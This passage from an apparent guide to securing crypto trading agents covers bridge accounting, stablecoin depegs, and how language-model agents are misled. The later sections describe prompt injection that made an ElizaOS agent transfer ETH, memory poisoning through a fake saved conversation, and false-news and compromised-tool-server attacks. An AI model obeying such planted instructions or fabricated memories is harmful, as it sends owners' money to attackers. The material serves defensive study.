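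In these simulations, the attacker controlled what the agent saw and knew how the system normally behaved. Someone who controls the example agent's only price feed would be in a similar position. If they reported a false fall in ETH from $2,500 to $2,250 through ordinary minute-to-minute movements, no analysis of the feed alone could distinguish it from a real one. But if the agent sold one ETH on an independent exchange after the reported fall and received $2,500, the sale would contradict the feed, so the attacker would have to falsify the result of the sale too to stay hidden.

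## Checking a value against other kinds of evidence

If an agent has already checked a price on seven exchanges, an eighth only adds another quote for the same price. The agent often learns more by working out what else must be true if a value is right, and checking that. For example, if 200,000 stablecoins came back over the bridge, the same number must have left the other blockchain. If a stablecoin is sound, its issuer should pay a dollar for it and hold enough assets to pay every holder.

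A mismatch does not always mean that a value is wrong, though, because the two values may be different quantities. A token's market price and its redemption value, for example, can be far apart and both be correct.

### Tokens released and tokens given up

A bridge that locks tokens on Ethereum and issues copies on another blockchain should always satisfy

tokens locked = copies in circulation + tokens in transit

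A token is in transit when it is locked on Ethereum but has no copy on the other chain, because the bridge has not yet issued the copy or has already destroyed ("burned") it.

Suppose the example agent's bridge holds 80 million stablecoins, with 79 million copies on the second blockchain and one million in transit. Someone uses a forged message to withdraw 20 million of the locked tokens, leaving 60 million to cover 80 million in claims. If everyone shared the loss equally, each copy would be worth 75 cents. The agent's balance would still be 500,000 copies, but they would be worth $375,000.

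The agent can test a single message in the same way. Before it counts 200,000 stablecoins as returned, it looks for a burn of that amount, with the same message number, on the second blockchain. The forged message in the KelpDAO theft would have failed this test because, according to OpenZeppelin, it had no source transaction. But the agent would have had to run the test using nodes that the attacker had not altered.

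The totals are easy to misread. If the agent reads the two blockchains a few minutes apart, ordinary transfers look like a mismatch. If the locked tokens back copies on five blockchains and the agent counts only four, it can miss a real shortage. The totals are also in tokens, not dollars, so they still match when the locked token is worthless.

### Redemption value and market price

USDe, a stablecoin issued by a company called Ethena, gives some holders the right to exchange it for other stablecoins. LlamaRisk (2025), in *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian*, a proposal to Aave, found that Ethena consistently paid one dollar less a 0.1 percent fee and network costs. A holder can calculate

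value from redeeming = amount × rate × (1 − fee) − network costs − cost of waiting

For 100,000 USDe, that is $99,900 before the last two items. If the market price is $0.97, selling brings at most $97,000, so redeeming brings about $2,900 more before those items. Traders who can redeem will normally buy at $0.97 and redeem until the gap closes. A gap that stays open suggests that traders can't redeem, don't trust the issuer, or can't reach the market where the token is cheap.

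A token's market price can fall far below its redemption value. WBETH, Binance's token for staked ETH, is a claim on at least one ETH. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* reports that WBETH fell to $430.65 on Binance in October 2025, on a day when ETH never traded below $3,435. WBETH's market price was therefore at least 87 percent below its redemption value.

A published redemption rate may not apply to a large holder. Blockworks found that the money Ethena kept ready for immediate redemptions averaged only 1.5 percent of the USDe supply. Redemptions beyond that amount depend on how fast Ethena can bring assets back from exchanges and lending services.

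### What the collateral would fetch

Multiplying an amount of tokens by the quoted price overstates what a seller would receive, because the sale itself lowers the price. In a simple pool with x tokens and y USDC, someone who sells d tokens receives, before fees,

proceeds = y × d ÷ (x + d)

In the earlier pool of 1,000,000 tokens and 1,000,000 USDC, the quoted price is one dollar, but selling 400,000 tokens would bring in only about $286,000. A lender that took those tokens as collateral and lent 75 percent of their quoted value would lend $300,000 and could not recover all of it by selling them.

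In the flash loan example, an attacker doubled this pool's price and borrowed $600,000 against the same 400,000 tokens. The tokens would have sold for only $511,000 even in the distorted pool, so a lender that made the comparison would have refused the loan. But a lender that offered 75 percent of the sale value would have lent $383,000 against tokens that would fetch only $286,000 once the attacker had sold. The lender therefore needs to measure the market's depth at times the borrower can't choose.

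Selling the collateral can never bring in more than the money in the pool, however high the price. The pool behind Nostra's $3.5 million loan contained little more than 1.5 Bitcoin, and Rekt reports one reconstruction that valued the collateral at about $421.

An estimate for one seller also assumes that nobody else is selling. Ten lenders holding 40,000 of the tokens each would expect about $38,500 apiece, or $385,000 in total, but if they all sold together, they would share $286,000. This matters for popular collateral. In an Aave proposal written with LlamaRisk, Chaos Labs estimated that a 5 percent fall in USDe could expose about $300 million of loans to liquidation.

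### Reserves and tokens issued

The simplest test of a stablecoin's backing is

backing per token = issuer's assets ÷ tokens issued

The agent can read the number of tokens from the ledger in every block. The assets backing them are often in banks or on exchanges, so the amount of those assets usually comes from a proof of reserves, a dated statement by the issuer or an outside firm of what the issuer holds.

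Suppose Monday's statement shows $102 million of assets and 100 million tokens. On Thursday somebody creates 80 million more tokens without paying for them. The issuer's website still shows 102 percent backing, but an agent that divides Monday's assets by Thursday's tokens gets 57 cents per token. Honest growth also causes a drop, though a smaller one, because Monday's statement leaves out new customers' deposits. A sudden drop is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove theft.

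Ethena normally publishes its proof-of-reserves statements weekly. After the market crash of October 2025 it released an extra one, in which firms including Chaos Labs, Chainlink, LlamaRisk and Harris & Trotter confirmed a surplus of about $66 million, according to ABMedia's *Ethena 發布額外儲備證明,確認 USDe 維持 6600 萬美元超額抵押狀態* (2025). The surplus was less than 1 percent of the USDe in existence, so a modest loss could have erased it before the next weekly statement.

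Even a current statement can count assets that the issuer can't use. LlamaRisk (2025), in *LlamaRisk Insights*, reported that Ethena had put many of its liquid assets into Aave, where it can withdraw them only if borrowers haven't taken all the money. In a worse case in November 2025, Elixir, the issuer of the stablecoin deUSD, wrote that it "remains fully backed", but roughly 90 percent of the remaining backing was a loan to the company Stream Finance. Elixir also said that Stream had allegedly decided not to repay (both statements appear in CoinGlass' *Elixir sunsets deUSD synthetic stablecoin following Stream Finance unwinding*). An owner who reads a proof of reserves should find out who checked it, when, whether it lists debts, and how much of the total consists of loans or the issuer's own tokens.

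### Test transactions and unpredictable queries

The agent can also act and check whether the data changes as expected. Engineers developed this idea for factories and power plants, where an attacker can record the sensors on a normal day and replay the recording while damaging the equipment. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding small random changes to the control signals. If a controller secretly turns a heater slightly up or down each minute, a real thermometer's readings will follow those changes. Readings recorded last week will follow last week's changes instead, so the controller can detect the replay. The random changes make the plant run a little less efficiently.

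An agent can do the same with a small trade. If it sells one ETH into a pool of 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million stablecoins, it should receive about 2,497.50 stablecoins and the pool's price should fall to about $2,495, ignoring fees. A node that replays old data will still show $2,500 for that block. If the agent varies the amount at random, an attacker can't prerecord the response.

The protection is weaker on a blockchain than in a factory because the test isn't secret. Algithami points out that pending transactions are publicly visible before they enter a block. Anyone who controls the agent's node can see the trade, apply the pool's formula and return the expected result. The test therefore catches stale or recorded data but not an attacker who monitors pending transactions.

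A small trade is also weak evidence of the price a large one would get. Selling 100 ETH into the same pool would fetch only about $2,273 per ETH. Similarly, sending 100 stablecoins over a bridge shows that the route works, but not that the bridge could pay out 200,000. An attacker who recognises a test can also leave it alone and move the price just before the main sale. At a fee of 0.3 percent, testing by selling one ETH every hour would cost about $66,000 a year, so the agent should use a tiny amount or test only before large transactions.

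An agent can check a node with fewer queries if the node's operator can't predict which answers will be checked. Suppose the node answers 200 requests a day, and the agent later picks 10 of those answers at random and checks them against an independent node. If 10 of the 200 answers are false, the agent has a 41 percent chance of catching at least one that day and will almost certainly catch one within two weeks. If only one is false, the agent will miss it 95 percent of the time. Random checks therefore work against a node that often returns false answers, but the agent should always verify the answers that lead to a large payment.

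### USDe on 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, crypto prices fell sharply after the United States threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. USDe dropped to $0.65 on Binance. AMBCrypto reports that it fell by only 5 percent on Bybit and 0.8 percent on Kraken, two other exchanges. LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) reports that Chainlink's feed moved by at most 0.65 percent and Pyth's by 4.3 percent.

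Many traders had borrowed from Binance against USDe, and Binance valued this collateral largely by the price on its own exchange. When it seized and sold one borrower's USDe, the sale lowered that price and exposed the next borrower to liquidation. At the Binance price, a trader who owed $75,000 against 100,000 USDe had only $65,000 of collateral, though Ethena would have paid about $99,900 for the same USDe.

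Binance denied that this had caused the wider crash. It said in a statement, reproduced in Deep News' *Binance* (2025), that the market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, while the severe falls in USDe and two other tokens came after 21:36. It paid about $283 million to users who had lost their positions because of those falls. Binance later acknowledged, in a report summarised in MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026), that its price indexes had given too much weight to its own order books.

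Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a post by two employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives USDe a larger role. Ethena backs part of USDe with ETH and offsets the risk with futures contracts that gain when ETH falls. The post argues that redemptions forced Ethena to sell ETH into a falling market. A reader's comment on the post objects that Ethena had over $9 billion of other stablecoins available and didn't need to sell any ETH. The post and the comment agree that USDe kept its value outside Binance.

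The strongest evidence that USDe was still sound is that people redeemed it. LlamaRisk traced about $894 million that left Binance and went to Ethena for redemption at face value within seven hours. LlamaRisk isn't neutral, since it helps certify Ethena's reserves and promotes its own pricing system in the same report, but anyone can check these transfers on the public ledger.

The price of $0.65 was still correct for anyone who had to sell on Binance at that moment, because the redemption value was available only to those who could get their USDe out. Binance had no direct link to Ethena's redemptions, according to an Ethena proposal that BitPush published. Its transfer system was also failing for some users between 21:18 and 21:51, so for part of the crisis a trader on Binance could be unable to get the 99.9 cents that USDe was worth elsewhere.

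As the lender, Binance could have held the collateral for a few hours and redeemed it, so the redemption value was the better guide to whether its loans were safe. Binance has since added redemption prices to its indexes, along with a soft price floor for USDe, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). The floor would help if October's events happened again, but it could do the same damage as the price floor for LUNA if USDe lost its backing.

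Aave avoided the problem by valuing USDe the same as USDT, the largest stablecoin, regardless of USDe's price. That protected borrowers but left Aave's lenders exposed if Ethena failed. LlamaRisk calculated that if USDe collapsed, people could buy it cheaply, deposit it at its old value and borrow as much as $5.5 billion before Aave reached its limits.

### The fixed price of USR

USR, a stablecoin from the company Resolv, suffered a smaller version of that loss five months later. According to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, an attacker obtained a key that could authorise new tokens, and the contract did not limit how many could be created. *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) describes how, on 22 March 2026, the attacker used about $300,000 to create 80 million USR and left with about $23.8 million in ETH.

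Nobody touched Resolv's reserves, so a statement of its assets would have shown nothing wrong. Sentora's *Market Incident Report* explains that the roughly $100 million that had backed about 100 million USR now backed 180 million, or 56 cents per token. AMBCrypto puts Resolv's total assets at $141 million. The difference of roughly $41 million is close to the $38.6 million of RLP reported in The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens*. RLP is a separate Resolv token meant to absorb losses before USR holders do. Even if USR holders received all $141 million, they would get only 78 cents per token.

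The market price fell much further, to $0.025, according to OAK Research's *The Resolv USR Hack*. But some lending markets on Morpho, a service where outside managers decide which loans depositors' money will fund, had fixed USR's price at one dollar. Anyone able to buy 100,000 USR at the lowest price could spend $2,500 and deposit the tokens as $100,000 of collateral. If the market lent 90 percent of the collateral's value, they could borrow $90,000 and never repay. c4lvin reports that such borrowing drained about $6.2 million, and that an automatic tool kept supplying USDC to the affected market while it was happening.

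According to Exponential's *The Key That Printed $25 Million*, the managers had fixed the price for much the same reason as Aave, to prevent brief dips from causing liquidations, and the same design had failed in January 2025 with a token called USD0++. CoinShares' *The xUSD collapse* describes another case, in which Euler valued $107 million of Stream's own stablecoin at a fixed $1.27 while its market price collapsed.

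One dollar may still have been the right value of USR for some holders. Resolv said it was preparing redemptions for those who had held USR before the theft, starting with approved users, so they had a reason to wait instead of selling for a few cents. But a lender that accepted USR after the theft could expect only the market price.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

The evidence an agent should prefer depends on what it is about to do.

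| Decision | Evidence to prefer | USDe on Binance | USR after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | What buyers would pay for the whole amount | $0.65 at the lowest | $0.025 at the lowest |
| Redeem | What the issuer will pay this holder, and when | About $0.999, after leaving Binance | Possibly $1 for earlier holders |
| Lend against it | What the lender could recover by selling or redeeming in time | Close to $1 if the lender could wait | A few cents at the lowest |
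| Hold | Current reserves divided by current tokens | Just over $1 | About $0.56 to $0.78 |

Lending is the hardest case to automate, because the right price changes when redemptions stop. Under LlamaRisk's proposal to Aave, the lending protocol would value USDe near a dollar while Ethena pays redemptions promptly and reports full reserves. If Ethena began to pay less than $0.999 per token, Aave's price would follow the amount paid. If redemptions stalled, it would move gradually towards the market price. One reply to the proposal opposed it on the grounds that it misjudged how Aave holds and liquidates its loans, and recommended a Chaos Labs system that Aave had already approved.

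Sometimes none of these figures matters. The example agent owes the same stablecoin that it keeps in reserve, so its 100,000 tokens would cancel 100,000 tokens of debt even if they were trading at 65 cents. If the agent sold them at that price, it would get $65,000 and still owe the full debt.

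## News, messages and tool outputs read by language models

Suppose a post on X reports that someone has robbed the example agent's bridge, so the stablecoins the agent holds on the second blockchain no longer have full backing. The agent can't take the median of the posts in its feed, because they are sentences about different things. It also can't reject the post for being unusual, since most important news is unusual. A false report can also use exactly the same words as a true one.

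If the agent believes a false post, it may sell its 500,000 bridged stablecoins into a simple pool that holds two million of them and two million USDC. The agent receives 400,000 USDC before fees. Whoever wrote the post can then buy those coins from the pool for 400,000 USDC and gain about $100,000 when the price recovers.

### Instructions and information

One way to attack an agent through text is prompt injection, where the text contains an instruction, such as a request to send ETH to a certain address. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried this on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents. They replied to an agent's post on X with a request to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account". The agent made the transfer, first on a test network and then on Ethereum with real money.

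The attack stopped working once the agent's software wrapped every reply in tags that marked it as untrusted data and the model was told not to follow instructions inside the tags.

The other way is information injection, where the attacker places false but ordinary-looking content in the material the agent treats as evidence. For example, a post falsely reporting a bridge hack contains no instructions. Marking the post as data doesn't help, because the agent is supposed to act on data.

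### Ten thousand trading decisions

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared the two kinds of attack in about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received a stock's price, technical indicators and news, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The attacker could only post text that reached the agent's news feed and didn't know which model the agent used.

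An attack counted as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it did without the added text. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs with no attack, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

| Added text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One concrete claim, such as an arrest | 79% |
| A panel of invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 62% |
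| A misleading selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague claims about market sentiment | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **All injected instructions** | **14%** |

Two short reports succeeded in every run on all 15 stocks. One claimed that the company's chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue.

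The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap. A quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools, and this agent had none. Excluding those attacks raises the rate for instructions to 16 percent. The low rate is also weak evidence that an on-chain agent would be safe, because the agent in the experiment could only trade a stock, while an on-chain agent can send money to any address.

An attack's success depended on what the agent had planned to do. Invented indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12 percent when the real indicators had led it to buy. Concrete false claims reversed every planned purchase. In a test on three stocks, adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed didn't protect the agent, although those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the false claim.

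In another set of attacks, based on events such as takeovers and export controls, 87 percent of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted. But when Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices, a single false item made little difference to the agent's account on average, because ordinary market movements had a larger effect. An attacker who wants to profit has to trade against the agent, as in the bridge example, and so needs some capital.

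### The words that make a claim convincing

Small changes in wording had a large effect. The report of the chief executive's arrest succeeded every time in its original form. When Wang and Saxena kept the claim but removed the source, such as "federal investigators", or the urgent wording, such as "BREAKING", it never succeeded. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" reduced the success of the strongest attacks by 60 to 80 percent.

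The fall from 100 percent to zero comes from a small test that used one stock for each basic report and ran each wording five times. It is good evidence that wording matters, but the effect may be smaller on other stocks.

An owner who filters out urgent posts that name a source will also block genuine breaking news, which looks the same. Wang and Saxena argue that, to the extent that true and false reports look alike, a filter that sees only the text of one item can't catch more false reports without also blocking more true ones. It needs other information, such as where the item came from.

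### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks with two larger models on five stocks. Two of the attacks were concrete claims, so they count double in the last column.

| Model | Concrete claim | Sentiment | Invented indicators | Agreeing sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
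| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its data, but the data contained nothing that could contradict a report of an arrest. GPT-5 ignored the arrest report for two stocks it didn't own, but often acted on it for the three it owned. GPT-5's reasoning ability therefore helped in some cases but didn't make it safer overall than GPT-4o.

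These tests probably understate the danger, because a marker flagged the false item as adversarial. In a separate test, Wang and Saxena put the 12 strongest event reports into the feed as ordinary headlines. These headlines changed 46 to 72 percent of each model's decisions, across four models from three companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every flagged item, but changed its decision 46 percent of the time without the flag.

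Most of these models were small or old by late 2026. Wang and Saxena's earlier review of trading designs has some newer evidence, in which gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash each sold an entire position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the false press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear how much better those would do.

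### Why several agreeing posts may count as one

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone has hacked the bridge today, and that a post like the one above is 20 times as likely to appear after a real hack as on a normal day. After one post, the chance of a hack is about 17 percent. A second post from someone who found out independently raises it to 80 percent, and a third to 99 percent. But if one person wrote all three, the chance stays at about 17 percent. The agent therefore needs to know how many people checked the facts, and it can't learn that by counting posts.

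Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested how easily a single author can manipulate forecasts based on news. They built systems that search 17.4 million news articles and estimate the probability of an event, then added false articles written by a language model. The test used 500 questions whose answers were already known. In one system, a single false article moved 56 percent of the forecasts that had contradicted it to the other side of the 50 percent mark. Ten articles moved 89 percent.

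Not all of that effect came from the false claims. Five balanced articles on the same subject moved 30 percent of forecasts upwards across the mark, compared with 74 percent for five false ones. The models were also very small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, some individual changes were extreme. After five false articles about missing reserves, one system put the chance that Tether, the issuer of the stablecoin USDT, would be insolvent in 2025 at 95 percent, up from 15 percent.

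Choosing articles more strictly for relevance made the problem worse. The attacker had written the false articles for the question, so they scored 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. When a system kept at most ten articles, about four were false. With a stricter standard and a limit of five, it still kept nearly four false articles, which made up most of its evidence.

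Articles moved the forecasts by the same amount whether Lu and Zhang labelled them as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. This seems to conflict with the finding that removing a source made the arrest report fail. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents give weight to attributions that forecasters ignore. The results may also differ because Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article, while Wang and Saxena changed the words of the claim.

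Neither experiment tested whether agreement between independent feeds would protect an agent. In Wang and Saxena's multi-source attack, one attacker wrote all the sources and put them in the same feed.

### When a tool supplies both the price and the explanation

Comparing a post with the market price doesn't help an agent detect manipulation if the same attacker controls both. Many agents get their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced a simulated trading agent's tool server with one that worked normally until a chosen date, then returned false prices along with matching posts from X and Reddit.

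On 22 October the server reported that Microsoft had fallen 61 percent to $200 and Apple 60 percent to $100. The agent spent 78 percent of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day, the server reported a rebound to $520.54 and $258.45, and the agent sold everything. At those prices it had made about $3,000 in a day, but the profit existed only in the false data. On the third day the agent also wrongly assumed that it still owned the Apple shares.

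This was one staged scenario, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work, or whether the false data caused the mistake on the third day. It also assumes a stronger attacker than one who can only post on X. But the prices and the posts both came from the compromised server, so the agent could not have detected the false data by comparing them and would have needed a price from another source.

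Yan and colleagues also tested the effect of false news when prices were correct. Over one month of simulated trading, an agent that chose its own tools returned 11.59 percent with genuine news, 7.81 percent with no news and 5.26 percent with false news. The agent therefore did worse with false news than with none, but a month is too short to rule out luck, and the simulation left out trading fees.

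The largest loss came from false information about an agent's own account. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, kept reading that it owned shares it had already sold. It kept selling them, building up a large bet against a rising market, and lost 61 percent of its money. The same kind of tampering made the first agent buy one stock repeatedly. Its return rose from 7.81 to 9.83 percent only because the stock happened to go up, so a profit is not evidence that an agent's data is sound.

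### Headlines that people and models read differently

An attacker can also alter a genuine headline without a person noticing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment that did this in two ways, by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a", and by adding text that the page hides from human readers.

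Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov fed the headlines to language models that rated them as good or bad news. A trading program combined the ratings with a price forecast. Altering the headlines on a single day reduced the program's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and by 17.70 points in the worst case. The two methods fooled FinBERT, a model trained to judge financial news, 67 and 99 percent of the time.

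Attacks that use lookalike letters or hidden text are easier to stop than a plain false statement, because software can convert the letters to ordinary ones and delete the hidden text before the model reads a headline. This takes a tiny fraction of a second, but it doesn't stop a false headline written in ordinary letters.

Ren and colleagues also describe a test closer to the example agent's situation, in which a program called AutoRedTrader attacked agents trading on Bitcoin data. AutoRedTrader writes false financial news and improves it by monitoring how an agent reacts. About 69 percent of its items influenced the agent's reasoning, but only 26.7 percent changed the trade. Wang and Saxena reported 62 percent, but the two studies used different agents and measures, so the gap doesn't show that crypto agents are safer.

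### False memories in on-chain agents

An agent that saves what it reads can act on a false statement long after the post has disappeared. After the tags stopped their first attack on ElizaOS, Patlan and colleagues planted instructions in the agent's memory by sending it a Discord message that imitated the format of its saved conversations. The message contained an invented exchange about where to send ETH and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message.

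ElizaOS used the same memory for all its users and platforms. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer ETH, it found the invented conversation in its history and sent the ETH to the attackers' address. The researchers carried out this transfer on a test network.

The CrAIBench benchmark includes more than 150 tasks, such as transferring tokens, trading and voting, and more than 500 attacks. It compares false records placed directly in the agent's memory with instructions hidden in the data the agent retrieves. Hidden instructions almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models tested, but false memories worked 55.1 percent of the time.

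The likely reason is that a model treats its own history as more trustworthy than a stranger's post. Most of the planted records were instructions, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness with a false fact, such as a note that the bridge has moved to a new contract. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem hasn't gone away. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

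### What deployed agents have lost

The OECD's public database of AI incidents and the AI Incident Database both list a theft on 4 May 2026 that involved Grok, the chatbot on X, and Bankrbot, an AI agent that can transfer crypto. According to the OECD's entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code that tricked Grok and Bankrbot into sending three billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok.

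CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports the explanation given by the founder of Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot. He said Grok had a wallet because Bankr automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's public posts could therefore move money. The attacker had also given the wallet a membership token that unlocked more transfer functions, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr has since recovered about 80 percent of the money.

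This was prompt injection, because the Morse code contained an instruction, not a false report. Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift, described earlier, involved no manipulated data. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) mentions what appears to be the same case and warns that users bear the cost of such mistakes.

Noda describes a much larger loss in *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever*, a post on the blog of a company that sells blockchain services. According to the post, attackers manipulated price feeds in early 2026 and caused AI trading agents to drain $45 million from DeFi services. But the post doesn't name an affected service, agent or transaction, so nobody can check the story on the ledger. Other versions of the story also come from company blogs.

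The monthly totals give another reason to doubt the $45 million theft. Noda dates the headlines about it to April 2026. The Defiant's *DeFi sets new hack record as April logs 28 exploits* puts that month's losses at $635 million, including $578 million from the KelpDAO and Drift Protocol thefts, which leaves $57 million for the other 26 exploits. A $45 million theft would have been almost four-fifths of that remainder and the third-largest of the month, so it should have left a clear record. Without one, it doesn't belong in the list of known losses.

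None of the documented cases above shows a deployed agent losing money because it acted on false news. That may mean such attacks are rare, but they would also be hard to recognise, because on the ledger a sale that follows a false headline looks like any other bad trade. An investigator would need a record of what the agent had read to tell the difference.

### Recording where each item came from

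Ren and colleagues recommend keeping such a record. For each input, the agent's software stores its source, its arrival time and every later decision that used it. If the example agent reads the false post on Monday, saves a note that the bridge is unsafe, and refuses to use the bridge on Thursday, the owner can trace the refusal back to the post and find any other decision that depended on it. Keeping the record adds almost no delay, but it prevents nothing unless the agent also uses it to decide what to trust.

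The simplest such rule is to accept news only from known publishers. Lu and Zhang tested this rule and two other defences on one of their forecasting systems.

| Defence | False articles added | Forecasts moved across 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five | 74% |
| Accept only 2,000 common publishers | Five from unknown publishers | 14% |
| Accept only 2,000 common publishers | Five with a forged publisher's name | 77% |
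| Make one forecast per article and take the median | One | 18% |
| Make one forecast per article and take the median | Five | 52% |
| Remove text that looks machine-written | Five, normal settings | None got through |
| Remove text that looks machine-written | Five, more varied wording | 67% |

The rates of 14 and 18 percent are close to what random variation alone produces, so the list of publishers works only if nobody forges a publisher's name. The software therefore has to verify the source through the publisher's own website or a digital signature instead of relying on the name in the article. The last defence also blocked 5 percent of genuine articles.

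A verified source can still be wrong or hacked. In 2013 attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The US stock market lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Waiting for a signed statement from the company concerned would have avoided that mistake, but such a statement may take hours, and the first true reports of a hack usually come without one.

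### Checking outside the feed

Like a median of prices, a median of one forecast per article can be manipulated by an attacker who controls enough of the inputs, in this case by publishing more articles. Evidence from outside the news is harder to fake. If an article reports a bridge hack, the agent can compare the locked tokens with the circulating copies, as described earlier. This takes a few seconds, or about 16 minutes on Ethereum if the agent waits for finality.

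Other claims can't be checked against the ledger. If a post reports the arrest of the stablecoin's founder, the agent has to wait until an organisation has confirmed it independently. Wang and Saxena recommend requiring separate feeds to agree, but they didn't test this. None of the 15 designs in their earlier review combines such a requirement with a check on where the news came from.

If the hack is real and the agent's bridged coins fall by another 10 cents while it checks the report, the delay costs it $50,000. In the earlier example, the agent lost $100,000 by selling at once on a false report.

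### Separating reading from deciding

Wang and Saxena also tested whether several models working together would resist false information better than one. They used eight stocks and one attack of each type. In the first arrangement, a news-analysis model passed a report to a risk-review model, which passed an assessment to the trading model. In the second, three analyst models wrote separate assessments, another model combined them, and the trading model read the result. In the third, three analyst models debated for two rounds before the trading model decided.

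| Arrangement | Success rate of false information |
|---|---|
| One model | 75% |
| Analyst, then risk reviewer | 28% |
| Separate analysts and a combined assessment | 9% |
| Debate | 74% |

After the debate, one false report looked like agreement among three analysts. The analysts who worked separately did better, although they all read the same feed. Their reports still repeated the false claim in every run, but the combined assessment was cautious enough that the trading model usually did nothing.

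Such caution may also lead the trading model to ignore a true report of an arrest if it has the same form as the false one. Wang and Saxena didn't test this. The arrangement is also slower. The three analysts can work at the same time, but the combined assessment and then the decision have to follow, so the agent waits for three model responses in a row instead of one. If each takes 10 seconds, the agent waits 30 seconds instead of 10.

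An owner can separate the two tasks more strictly by having the reading model fill in a short form with the event, the organisation concerned, the source and the time. An ordinary program then decides which checks to run. The form has no field for a hidden instruction to transfer money, so the model can't pass one on to the program. A false report of a hack still fits the form, so the program must check it before moving any money.

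### Protecting memory

The owner should keep strangers' messages out of the memory that the agent consults before a transaction. The agent also shouldn't rely on memory for facts it can look up, such as its balances and debts, which it can read from the ledger in about a second. Checking the ledger would have prevented the kind of loss described in *TradeTrap*, where an agent kept selling shares it no longer owned.

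Telling the model to be careful isn't enough. Patlan and colleagues instructed it to ask the user for confirmation before any financial transaction, but planted false memories often led it to skip this step. One described a vote as "Pre-approved, confirmation not required."

Training worked much better. After a model with 14 billion parameters was trained on 2,199 blockchain tasks with false memories added, along with 3,000 ordinary tasks, the success rate of the attacks fell from 85.1 percent (103 of 121) to 1.7 percent (two of 121). The trained model was also slightly better at its normal work, and this defence adds no delay when the agent runs. But the test covered only simple, single-step tasks, and the attacks were of the same general kind as those in the training data, so a new kind of false memory might still work.

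The program that signs transactions can check payments without relying on the model. It can hold a list of approved addresses that the model can't change, and ask the owner before sending money anywhere else. The owner may take hours to answer, but the lending contract would be on the list, so the agent could still repay its debt at once when the price of ETH falls.

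## Acting when sources disagree, and testing the defences

An agent that runs all these checks will often get conflicting results. A price may carry valid signatures but differ from the market price, or two exchanges may agree while a third returns no data. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, should decide what to do next, because a false report that caused the conflict could also cause the model to ignore its rules.

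The program first discards reports that are forged or too old. It then counts sources that share a vendor, exchange or pool as one. If enough independent sources agree, it accepts the value for any transaction smaller than the cost of falsifying those sources. Otherwise it chooses one of the other responses below.

| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Enough independent sources agree | Three unrelated exchanges show $2,500 |
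| Accept with a smaller limit | The evidence is incomplete, but a small mistake is affordable | Sell 20 ETH instead of 80 |
| Wait | Better evidence will arrive soon and delay is cheap | Wait for finality before counting a bridge transfer |
| Use a fallback | The main source has failed and an equally strong one works | Switch to a second oracle network |
| Stop | The sources conflict and a mistake would be expensive | Refuse to take a new loan |
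| Call a person | The rules don't cover the case and it can wait for hours | Approve a payment to a new address |

Algithami proposes a format for the program's answer, the Policy Decision Record, which is a signed approval or refusal that applies to one intended transaction and soon expires. The record can also tighten the conditions, for example by lowering the amount the agent may spend.

### Opposite defaults for repaying and borrowing

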